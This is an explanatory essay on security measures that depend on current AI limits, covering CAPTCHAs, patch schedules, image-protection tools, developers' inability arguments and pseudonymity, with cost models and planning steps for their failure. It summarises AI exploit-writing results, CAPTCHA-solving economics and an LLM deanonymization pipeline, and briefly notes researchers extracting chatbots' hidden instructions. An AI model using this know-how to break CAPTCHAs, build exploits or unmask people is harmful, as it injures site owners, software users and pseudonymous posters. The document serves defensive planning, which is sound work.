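# Defences that depend on what AI cannot yet do, and how to plan for their failure

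## Defences that work because AI cannot yet do something

Security measures work by making some task too hard for an attacker, and sometimes the task is hard only for machines. A website that makes visitors read warped letters keeps out automated programs as long as programs read such letters badly. A family that trusts a familiar voice on the telephone is safe from most impostors as long as software cannot copy the voice. These measures can stop working even when their owner runs them correctly, because somebody elsewhere has built a better AI system.

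An *AI limit* is something that AI systems currently cannot do, or cannot do reliably or cheaply enough for an attacker to use. An *interim defence* is a security measure that will lose most of its value once a particular AI limit disappears. Its *useful life* is the time from deployment until it no longer deters or stops the attackers its owner had in mind. An interim defence can keep some value after the limit disappears, because an outdated puzzle still turns away the crudest programs, and a defence that no longer works against organised criminals can still work against amateurs.

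### The life of one puzzle

A familiar example is the CAPTCHA, a small test that websites put in front of sign-up forms and comment boxes to stop programs from filling them in thousands of times. For years the usual test was a word in distorted letters, which people could read and software could not. In December 2014, the product manager of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA service, reported that AI could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and concluded that such text was, on its own, "no longer a dependable test" (Shet, 2014, *Are you a robot?*).

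Google had prepared for this. A year earlier it had added software that judged visitors by their behaviour before, during and after the puzzle, and the new version let many of them through after they ticked a box. Doubtful cases still got a puzzle. One new puzzle was to pick out the photographs of cats, which relied on AI's limits in recognising things in photographs instead of its limits in reading bent letters.

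The old puzzle stayed in service for years. Google deprecated the first version of reCAPTCHA in May 2016 and switched it off in April 2018, according to its changelog. Two months before the shutdown, the forum user Backit (2018) worked out in *Google dismiss recaptcha v1* that Mailhide, a tool for hiding e-mail addresses behind a puzzle, would probably stop working too, and asked whether there was any solution. The support staff began their reply with the 2014 announcement, a warning that had been public for three years.

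It is harder to say when distorted text stopped being a useful defence. The shutdown date doesn't help, and the announcement gives only a rough estimate, because the 99.8% came from Google's own research and some spammers may have reached that accuracy earlier and others later.

AI also learned to solve photograph puzzles and the game-like puzzles that came after them. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models on a puzzle named Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row, and the models succeeded 80 to 90% of the time. The researchers propose 27 new puzzle types that exploit AI's weaknesses in perception, memory and action. AI agents (systems that operate a browser by themselves) solved fewer than one in ten. This defence is also interim, because it relies on another current limit of AI. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), a paper on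 another family of puzzles, gives a reason to expect such defences to keep failing, because once people can label examples of a task in bulk, developers can train a model to do it.

### Whose limit it is

The website puzzle works only while the attacker's tools cannot solve it. A trusted voice on the telephone was a similar defence, though nobody designed it as one, and it worked only while those tools could not imitate the voice. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a fake of her daughter's voice told her of legal trouble.

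Slow patching also depends on what AI cannot yet do, though few firms would list it among their defences. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Customers who install the fix weeks later are safe in the meantime largely because writing an exploit, a program that makes use of the flaw, takes skilled work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview, a model from their own company Anthropic, a list of 100 known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The model picked 40 that looked usable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One of the more difficult exploits took under a day and cost under $2,000. Each exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks.

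Other defences depend on the limits of a company's AI that processes data people want to protect. Artists use Glaze and NightShade, programs that add faint distortions to a picture so that an image generator trained on it will learn the wrong thing. The University of Cambridge (2025) put their downloads at almost nine million. The company that trains the generator may mean the artist no harm and may never notice the distortions, but the protection still depends on whether its software can cope with them.

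A defence can also depend on the limits of the AI system being guarded. A developer may argue that its model is safe to use because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question (an inability argument), but the next model may have that ability. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later Carlini and colleagues quoted that sentence to show how far Mythos Preview had moved beyond that limit. The sentence was still true of Opus 4.6, but it no longer offered reassurance about Anthropic's models in general.

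How a limit ends depends on whose limit it is. An attacker has to get a capable tool, while a company may already have both the pictures and the model. A developer removes the limit when it trains a successor, and may do so unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

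### Cannot, cannot reliably, cannot cheaply

People mean different things by "AI cannot do this". Strictly, it means that no available system ever succeeds. Such limits are rarer than they look, because a test covers only the systems in it. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of website puzzle. On one type, which has the visitor restore a set of tiles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same developer, solved 96.5%.

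More often, AI systems can do the task but frequently fail. In that test, average success across all ten puzzle types ranged from 9.4% to 90%, depending on the model. How much protection a low success rate gives depends on what happens after a failed try. If a program succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 64% after 20 tries and 90% after 45. A website that offers a new puzzle after every mistake allows that many tries, while blocking the visitor after three mistakes limits the chance to 14%, unless the attacker can return under a new address.

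Liu and colleagues call even a 50% machine pass rate a critical failure and want the rate near zero, because a single breach can give access to sensitive data. That standard is right for systems that hold such data. But one junk message in a comment box does little harm, so a puzzle that only slows the flow of junk may be worth using there.

Occasional success is most useful to an attacker who can reuse it. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Even two might be enough, because an exploit can work against many copies of a program that still has the flaw. Mozilla had already fixed these particular flaws in the next version. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic was testing its own models, but an outside analysis, Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber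 capabilities overhyped*, also finds a big jump in its index of cyber abilities.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. For the reasons above, "not reliably" is less reassuring than it sounds, and the finding covers one model as it stood in April 2026.

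Cost can also deter attackers. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For under $20,000, it found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed, so the figure to plan with is the average cost per success, *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of a try and *p* is its chance of success. Whether the total is too much depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and a sum that makes no sense for posting spam is small to a gang that holds hospitals to ransom.

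It is risky to assume that attackers cannot afford AI capable of finding what the best model finds, because cheaper models may be enough. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, publicly available models. This does not prove that those models would have made the discoveries unaided, since a finding is easier to reproduce once it has been announced.

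### Failures of other kinds

Many defences fail for reasons other than an AI limit disappearing, such as bugs. For 17 years, a file-sharing service in the FreeBSD operating system accepted up to 400 bytes of login data into a space with room for 96, which allowed an outsider to take over the machine. The AI model Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit, but the login check was not an interim defence, because once the developers correct the length check, a better model cannot bring the flaw back.

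Defences that rely on a secret can also fail because the secret gets out, and Rescorla notes that an attacker has to succeed only once. Rescorla describes cameras that sign their pictures cryptographically to prove where they came from. An attacker who extracts the key from one camera can use it to sign forgeries. Secret designs leak too. Some companies have tried to keep the wording of their chatbots' hidden instructions secret, but researchers have repeatedly got the chatbots to print it.

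The owner of a defence can patch a bug, replace a stolen key, or move to a design that does not need the secret. No similar repair is possible once AI gains an ability the defence assumed it lacked, because that ability remains available. Rescorla points out that a developer who has published a model for anyone to download cannot take it back.

An *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and changes method to defeat it, can succeed without waiting for a new generation of AI. Rescorla expects detectors of AI-generated content to keep losing to the best evasion techniques, since the attacker can observe the detector. Spammers can pay people to solve the puzzles that their programs fail. An owner who watches only for better models will miss both kinds of attack.

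### The dispute over temporary protection

People disagree about whether anyone should knowingly deploy an interim defence. Critics say it creates false confidence. LightShed is a program that finds and removes the distortions artists add to their pictures, and its researchers say in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that the tools that add these distortions offer "only a false sense of protection". The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected the distortions added by one such tool, NightShade, with 99.98% accuracy. False confidence does harm when people act on it. An artist may publish a portfolio she would otherwise have kept private, and a firm with a puzzle on its sign-up page may put off the identity checks it needs.

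Defenders of temporary measures answer that nearly all security buys time, and that time has value. Manufacturers rate safes by the minutes they resist a burglar. In cryptography, Carlini and colleagues recall, the search for a new standard hash function, SHA-3, began in 2006 although its predecessor was unbroken and still is. They apply the same thinking to their own model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who could then start securing important software before models of similar ability spread. (The account is favourable to Anthropic, which sells AI models.) Flaws fixed during the head start stay fixed. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* adds that much depends on which abilities improve first. Defenders gain if AI helps people write and test patches quickly, because attackers then have less time to exploit a flaw before the patch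 is installed. Otherwise, attackers keep that window.

Neither side has quite the evidence it needs. The LightShed figure measures how well software can spot the distortions, not what artists believed or what they published as a result. A temporary defence helps only if people use the time it gives them, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that the model had found. The critics are most convincing where the owner forgets that the defence is temporary, or where its failure exposes things it protected earlier. A sign-up form that kept out bots last year has already provided its benefit, but a company that copied a protected picture last year could still remove the distortions once a better program exists.

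So the decision has to go case by case, whether it concerns a puzzle, a trap for AI hacking agents or a developer's claim that its own model is too weak to do harm. It comes down to six questions, best taken in this order because the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. Which AI limit does the defence rest on, and whose limit is it?
2. What does the defence achieve while the limit holds, against adaptive attackers as well as careless ones?
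3. How long will the limit last for the attackers who matter?
4. How will the defence fail, how soon will its owner notice, and will the failure expose what it protected earlier?
5. Does the benefit over the useful life outweigh the running cost and the loss at the end?
6. How will the owner test the defence, replace it and retire it?

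## Finding the AI limit a defence rests on

Few owners have written down the AI limit their defence depends on, and many don't know there is one. A firm that installs updates on the second weekend of each month probably picked that date to suit its staff. Whether the schedule is safe also depends on how fast attackers work, but perhaps nobody mentioned that at the time.

Four steps bring the assumption into the open:

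1. Write it as one sentence: "This holds because no AI can do X for less than Y."
2. Suppose that an AI system can do X as well as an expert, for a few dollars.
3. List whatever protection remains.
4. Class each item on the list as friction or as a hard barrier.

*Friction* is protection that makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive but not impossible. A *hard barrier* stops an attack however much effort the attacker puts in, unless the barrier has a flaw.

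X should be a task that somebody could set an AI system as a test. "No AI can break into our network" is too vague, because a break-in takes many abilities and the owner needs to know which one is missing. Y is the most an attacker would pay. Spammers and extortionists would pay different amounts, so the same defence may need a separate sentence for each. The owner should compare Y with the average cost per success.

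The second step deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that AI can do X, because this shows how much of the defence depends on AI being unable to do it. If the owner asks whether AI can do X today, the discussion turns to test scores, and the answer is soon out of date. The assumed price stays at a few dollars because even a small price matters to some attackers. Someone who wants a million junk accounts can't pay three dollars for each, but someone targeting one particular company can easily afford it.

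Once software can cheaply read the distorted letters on a sign-up form, for example, the site may still limit the number of accounts per network address or ask for a telephone number. Attackers can get more addresses and numbers, so both measures only slow them down. That may be enough for a comment box, but a payment service would need a defence that is harder to get around.

### Telling friction from a hard barrier

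For the fourth step, it helps to ask what an attacker with endless patience would still lack. If they would lack nothing, the defence relies only on friction.

The security company TrustedSec's essay *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* gives good examples of things an attacker can't get through patience. If a computer has no network route to another part of the company, a better model won't give the attacker one. A flawless phishing e-mail may fool an employee, but a FIDO2 security key, a login device that works only on the genuine site, still won't release the credential. Training staff to spot such e-mails, by contrast, is friction, and it becomes less effective as attackers' writing improves.

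TrustedSec thinks much of the commentary on AI attacks is overblown, because a blocked program stays blocked however capable the attacker's model is. AI mainly lets attackers keep trying with little effort. That hurts companies whose security depends on hidden detection rules, undocumented settings and attackers getting frustrated.

Product brochures can mislead anyone filling in the list. According to the same essay, hardly any company has a single continuous defence. Most have years of overlapping products, with exceptions for old systems and controls that log a violation without blocking it. A control is a hard barrier only where the company enforces it, and AI makes the gaps easier to find.

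Some assumptions are hard to write down because they don't look like defences. WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites, and after more than twenty years of scrutiny it was natural to think that somebody would already have found any serious hole in its core. In 2026 the researcher Adam Kues gave four AI agents the source code and told them to attack a typical deployment, because models otherwise tend to succeed by choosing settings that nobody uses. The agents found a way for an outsider without a login to take over a standard installation. TrustedSec commented that "many eyes" had only ever been an assumption about where people would look, and was never a control.

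### Software defences and Mythos Preview

Browsers and operating systems always contain flaws, but their users have been fairly safe, partly because turning a flaw into a working exploit took rare skill. The assumption can be written as "These flaws do limited harm because no AI can write an exploit for less than an expert earns in days or weeks."

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview describes two fairly direct tests of that sentence. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 further cases. In the Linux test, more than half of Mythos Preview's 40 attempts succeeded. Besides the exploit that cost under $2,000, Carlini and colleagues document one that took half a day and cost under $1,000. Both cost more than the few dollars of the second step, but many criminals could already afford them.

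In the Firefox test, the researchers attacked an imitation of the part of the browser that runs a page's code, without the sandbox, the layer that confines a page after an attacker has taken it over. The test therefore shows the model's ability, but not what protection remains against an attacker who uses it. Both documented Linux exploits needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, although Carlini and colleagues say they are reporting others of similar complexity that don't need it.

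*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two later tests that fill part of the gap. One of them, ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and keeps V8's own sandbox in place. Every model could trigger the flaws, and Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though another did twice with proprietary tooling.

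The other test, *ExploitGym* (2026), covers 898 repaired flaws in ordinary applications, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview also broke into another 69 targets through a different flaw. An owner who lists only the protection around a known flaw would have missed those break-ins. *ExploitGym* lets testers switch individual defences on and off, which is a good way to find out what each one adds, but these results come from runs with the defences off.

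Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, and Anthropic ran its own models in both tests. But outside researchers built the tests, and the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts.

### Whether hard barriers last

Based on their work, Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that mainly make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They say hard barriers remain important and name two. W^X is a rule that no area of memory may be both writable and executable, and address randomisation places the kernel at an unpredictable location in memory each time the machine starts.

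Carlini and colleagues' own results support this only in part. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack. The researchers attribute the failure to the kernel's layered defences.

The model did better when it attacked from inside the machine. Starting from an ordinary user account, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. It bypassed several defences, including address randomisation, which it defeated by using a second flaw that revealed the hidden location. It also found a place where the kernel deliberately discloses an address. The report names address randomisation as one of two hard barriers, although the model had already bypassed it in the report's own experiments.

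This isn't quite a contradiction, because address randomisation depends on a secret. It stops an attacker who has one flaw and doesn't know the secret, but a suitable second flaw can reveal it. These models are good at finding flaws, so against an attacker who has such a model, address randomisation is closer to friction and adds only the work of finding one more flaw. The owner can allow for this by writing next to each hard barrier what an attacker would need to get past it. If AI can supply that, as it can with a second flaw, the barrier should count as friction. A missing network route is still a hard barrier, because AI can't supply the route.

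It is also hard to tell what stopped the remote attacks on Linux, because a model can fail every attempt at a long attack whose steps are merely tedious. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in three runs out of ten, and no earlier model had completed it, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of runs would require a success rate of about 96% per step. A model with a 90% success rate per step would finish only about 3% of runs, and would probably fail ten times in a row. The network would then seem to have a hard barrier, even though a slightly better model could get through.

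A barrier that everyone assumes is there can also be missing. Standard protections should have hindered Mythos Preview when it exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, but the compiler setting in use put no overflow check in the vulnerable function, and FreeBSD doesn't randomise the location of its kernel. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the code, and that only trying to exploit it showed otherwise.

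### Patch schedules

Kevin Jones, who heads information security at Bayer, explained the assumption behind patch schedules at the Infosecurity Europe conference, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. When a fix comes out and no exploit is public, a company normally gives itself seven to ten days to test the fix and roll it out, because attackers used to need about that long to work out the flaw, write an exploit and use it widely. Waiting a week is therefore safe only if no AI can turn a published fix into a working attack in less than a week, so the limit this defence rests on is a time rather than a price.

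In May 2026 a research team used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to build an exploit from a security fix for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites. Drupal had announced in advance that a critical fix was coming, and the team had Claude Code watch for it. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a column by one of the researchers, reports that the exploit was working 51 minutes after the fix was published, though Claude got stuck once and a person had to help. The columnist estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

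Criminals have been nearly as fast. In August 2026 the makers of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, published a security advisory. Four days later an attacker began building exploits with automated tools, and broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting. The security company GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, as Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports.

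Averages are less reliable than these cases. Vendors told Jones that attackers now take six hours and 40 minutes from the release of a fix. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, gave an average of under 20 hours in April 2026, but Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cautions that the figure may be less relevant than it looks. The tracker measures the time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation, so it leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. Its average indicates how quickly attackers move when they exploit a flaw, but is a poor guide to the risk from any one flaw.

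Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing a fix rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*.

If an exploit costs a few dollars and takes an hour, the time needed to build it protects nobody. The remaining protection depends on where the flawed program sits. TrustedSec suggests asking whether an attacker can reach the program at all, whether the flaw exists in a common configuration, whether the attacker's other requirements are realistic, and whether success yields more than a crash. A program on an isolated network may have a hard barrier in front of it, so its fix can wait. The same program facing the internet often has only friction, such as a firewall rule that recognises known attacks. Friction can still be worth having, since a web firewall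 defeated at least one of the PaperCut attempts.

Several authorities revised their deadlines for fixing software flaws in similar ways in 2026. On 10 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued a directive to federal agencies, noting that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and attacks on the flaw. The directive ranks flaws by whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the most urgent cases, civilian agencies have three calendar days to fix the product, disable it or take it off the internet, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. Deadlines for flaws already under attack had averaged two to three weeks, according to SC Media's *CISA reportedly considers 3-day patch deadline for KEV flaws*, which cites Reuters. The directive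 also lets agencies delay lower-risk fixes.

FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, went further and expects organisations to fix internet-facing flaws under active attack within 12 hours, exposed critical flaws within a day, and other serious flaws within five days.

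Vendors and researchers have also shortened their schedules. On 28 May 2026, Oracle began issuing critical fixes every month in addition to its quarterly releases. It attributed the change to how fast AI now finds flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic's reasons, which amount to the first step of the procedure done after the fact. The old policy assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else would soon find the same flaw. Anthropic says neither assumption still holds.

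Critics of the new deadlines doubt that people can keep up. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers will eventually burn out and give up, according to ITPro. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners called the Indian deadlines a logistical nightmare for global firms and warned of rushed fixes. The workload is also growing, as the research company VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than double the total for 2025.

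Shorter deadlines help against some attackers. A company that fixed its PaperCut server or took it offline within three days of the advisory would have beaten the August attacker by a day, but the median 43 days would have been far too late. Three days is still a long time compared with 51 minutes, and no deadline helps if the attack comes before the fix. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in the web programming language PHP, four days before the flaws were published in October 2026. The next reported attempts came 19 minutes after publication.

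Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* reports that Dick O'Brien of Symantec, who gave the 19-minute figure at a conference in Dublin, concluded that companies should measure how fast they reduce the danger instead of how fast they patch. The Drupal researcher argues for the same change, and distinguishes systems that are "unpatched and exposed" from those that are "unpatched and mitigated". Restricting access to the flawed function, or switching it off for a few days, can protect the system while the company tests the permanent fix. This approach seems right for anything that faces the internet, provided somebody checks that the restriction blocks the attack.

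### Pseudonymous accounts

People who post under a pseudonym rely on a defence that nobody runs for them. Investigators have long been able to identify some of these people from details they let slip, such as a former employer or the town they live in, but this took hours of skilled work per person, so few people were worth identifying. The sentence for this defence is "This account is safe because nobody can link it to a name without several hours of an investigator's work." Privacy researchers call this kind of protection *practical obscurity*, and by the definition above it is entirely friction.

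Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much protection online anonymity still gives. So that they could check the results, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and software removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which at that success rate works out to roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

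The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent proposed 11 names from the 33 interviews that discussed past research. The researchers judged nine correct, though they couldn't fully verify this.

A larger experiment shows which AI ability made the difference. The task was to match a LinkedIn profile to the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. First, a language model extracts revealing details from the posts. A search then picks the 100 most similar accounts, and stronger models choose the most likely match and check it. Finally, the system uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer, so an attacker can make fewer mistakes by answering less often.

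Lermen and colleagues score the method by *precision* (the share of answers that are right) and *recall* (the share of people it finds). For comparison, they adapted an older statistical method, first used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI summaries and similarity search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
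| The same, with models choosing and checking the match | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Software that only searched for similar accounts could narrow the list of candidates but could not reliably confirm a match. An attacker who wanted to be almost certain of each match would have identified fewer than one person in twenty with it. Once models compared the candidates and judged the evidence, the figure rose to nearly half. The defence had therefore depended on AI being unable to make that judgement, rather than on it being unable to search millions of posts.

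The results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Users who link their forum account to their real name aren't trying to hide, and may have left more clues than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the low rate of false matches should carry over to real attacks even if the recall doesn't. They also split the histories of Reddit users in two and tried to match the halves, which avoids relying on people who had given their names. With 10,000 candidates, the method matched about a third of users at 99% precision. But two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that somebody has deliberately kept separate.

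The third step leaves few defences. Websites can add friction by limiting bulk downloads and blocking programs that copy many posts. AI companies can train models to refuse requests to identify people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that such refusals will achieve much, because their method consists of ordinary-looking tasks such as summarising a profile or ranking search results.

The only hard barrier to identification is not having posted the details. In a test on people who discuss films in different Reddit communities, those who had posted less were harder to find. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Careful editing may still help. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which language models often identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with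 anonymised court rulings. But a court can remove details before it publishes a ruling, whereas someone with ten years of forum posts has to assume that other people already have copies.

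## Measuring what a defence buys while the limit holds

Once the owner of a defence knows which AI limit it rests on, the next step is to measure how much protection the limit gives while it lasts. CAPTCHAs are a good case to study because they are more than twenty years old, researchers have broken them many times, and attackers buy solutions at known prices.

### A wager on unsolved problems

In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford proposed basing security on unsolved AI problems. They took their model from cryptography, where a code is safe because nobody knows a fast way to do some calculation, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. By their definition, most people must be able to pass a CAPTCHA, and anyone who writes a program that passes it too often must be able to use that program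 to solve the AI problem behind it. The problem counts as hard if AI researchers agree that it is, since nobody has proved that reading distorted letters is difficult for a machine.

The four researchers saw a benefit either way. If nobody breaks the test, websites can use it to tell people from programs, and if somebody does, there is now a program that solves a problem no program could solve before.

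The second half of that promise has held up poorly. Some early attacks were the kind of research the four had hoped for, such as the program Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik used to break a visual CAPTCHA that same year. Most recent breaks are by-products of general models that developers built for other purposes. Even when a break does advance AI, the site owner is left with the junk accounts. An attacker can also beat any CAPTCHA without solving an AI problem, by paying a person to complete it.

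### What it costs to get through

When a business sells CAPTCHA solutions, the customer's program forwards the puzzle, a worker solves it, and the answer comes back in time to submit it. Motoyama and colleagues studied this market in 2010 and argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged economically, by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the puzzle protects. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites measured prices of 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle, with workers getting 80 to 90% right on the first try.

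So a puzzle that ordinary people can pass doesn't exclude anyone who will spend a few cents. It puts a price on each entry. For an attacker who uses AI, the price is the average cost per success:

cost per pass = cost per attempt (*c*) ÷ success rate (*p*)

If an attempt costs $0.002 and succeeds 10% of the time, a pass costs $0.02 on average. An attacker who wants thousands of accounts can plan with that average. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of getting just one account would need to budget for 22 attempts, or $0.044.

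The same formula applies to hired people. At 1 cent a puzzle and 85% accuracy, a pass costs about 1.2 cents, which is less than it costs with the AI in the example. A site can count only on the lower of the two prices, at least against attackers who know where to buy solutions. If each AI attempt costs 0.2 cents, AI becomes cheaper than people once it passes more than 17% of the time. Improvements in AI don't affect the lower price until that point, but each one after it reduces the price, down to 0.2 cents for an AI that never fails.

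This threshold is more useful than a fixed pass rate. Wang and colleagues treat a puzzle as broken when models pass it more than 40% of the time, and Liu and colleagues want the machine pass rate close to zero. But a model that costs 5 cents an attempt wouldn't undercut the human solvers in this example even if it passed every time.

Limiting the number of tries changes the sum in a way that is easy to get wrong. The limit doesn't raise the cost of the attempts themselves, which still comes to *c*/*p* per pass. What it adds is the cost of starting again. If a fresh start costs *s*, say for a new network address, and the site allows *k* tries each time, then

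cost per pass = *c*/*p* + *s* / (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If each address gets three tries and a new address costs 1 cent (a made-up price), the cost per pass rises from 2 cents to 5.7 cents for the AI that passes 10% of the time, and from 1.2 cents to about 2.2 cents for the human service. A limit on tries therefore raises costs most for unreliable solvers, and loses much of its effect as they improve.

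### Turning the price into a benefit

The puzzle's benefit is the abuse it makes unprofitable at that price, minus the time it takes from users and the people it shuts out. When a pass costs 1.2 cents, a fake account that earns a spammer half a cent isn't worth making, but one that collects a $10 sign-up bonus is, and would be even if a pass cost $5. The same puzzle at the same price can therefore give two sites very different amounts of protection, depending on what their attackers are after. The puzzle also stops careless attackers who run an old script that can't solve it and never look for a service that can.

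Liu and colleagues' study gives an idea of how much such a defence burdens genuine users. People took 31 seconds on average to solve one of the study's new puzzles. On a site with 100,000 genuine sign-ups a day, that would take about 860 hours of people's time daily. In a group with a background in computing, 98.8% of attempts succeeded. Among eight people without one, 85.2% of attempts did, and the oldest participant, in their eighties, passed two thirds of the puzzles. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but if the group's 85.2% rate held, nearly 15,000 of the 100,000 would fail at the first try.

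Site owners can estimate how much abuse a puzzle prevents by leaving it out for a small random share of visitors and comparing how much abuse follows in each group. This is better than counting failed puzzles, because that count includes people who misjudged a picture and misses programs that pass, which look like customers. Weighing the benefit against what happens when the defence fails is a separate calculation.

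### From bent letters to picture grids

The formula leaves out a second source of protection that CAPTCHAs had for most of their history. An attacker first had to build a solver, and a solver for one design often failed on the next. If a solver costs *F* to build and yields *N* passes, building it adds *F*/*N* to the cost of each pass. A site could make the attacker pay to build a solver again by changing the puzzle.

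Researchers on the attacking side worked to bring this cost down. In their history of the subject, Liu and colleagues cite *The End Is Nigh*, a 2014 paper by Bursztein and colleagues that presented a generic method for text puzzles in place of a separate attack on each design. That year Google stopped relying on distorted text alone and introduced photographs. By 2016 Sivakorn and colleagues had published an attack on the picture puzzles, and further attacks on Google's picture grids followed in 2020 and 2024. Companies such as Arkose Labs moved on to small games in which the visitor turns an object or matches icons, and these held up against software that could only recognise things.

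General AI models reduce *F* to almost nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks needed training data and a design made for the task, whereas these models can work directly from the picture and the instruction. Changing the puzzle still helps if the new one is hard for current models, but it no longer forces every attacker to build a new attack.

### Existing puzzles against general models

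In a study first published in December 2025, Wang and colleagues gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types, first with the instruction that a visitor would see and then with a prompt written to help. The second prompt raised the average pass rate only from 42.3% to 43.4%. Pass rates varied far more by puzzle type. Eleven types counted as broken, with average pass rates above 40%, and one more was approaching that level. The other six stayed below 20%, including adding up the dots on dice, clicking icons in a given order and placing a dot at the end of a path.

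The models' written reasoning shows what went wrong. GPT-5 could say what to do but couldn't locate or count things precisely enough. On one path puzzle, it described tracing the route correctly, then clicked more than 700 pixels from the target. On a dice puzzle, it explained the rule and listed its sums, but got 92 instead of 69.

With GPT-5, a pass on the broken types cost less than 10 cents, and a pass on the hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much. Human solvers cost one or two cents, so these figures are less dramatic than the pass rates. AI may have been cheaper than people on the easiest puzzles, but it was probably still more expensive on many of the others, and an attacker would have hired people for the hard types.

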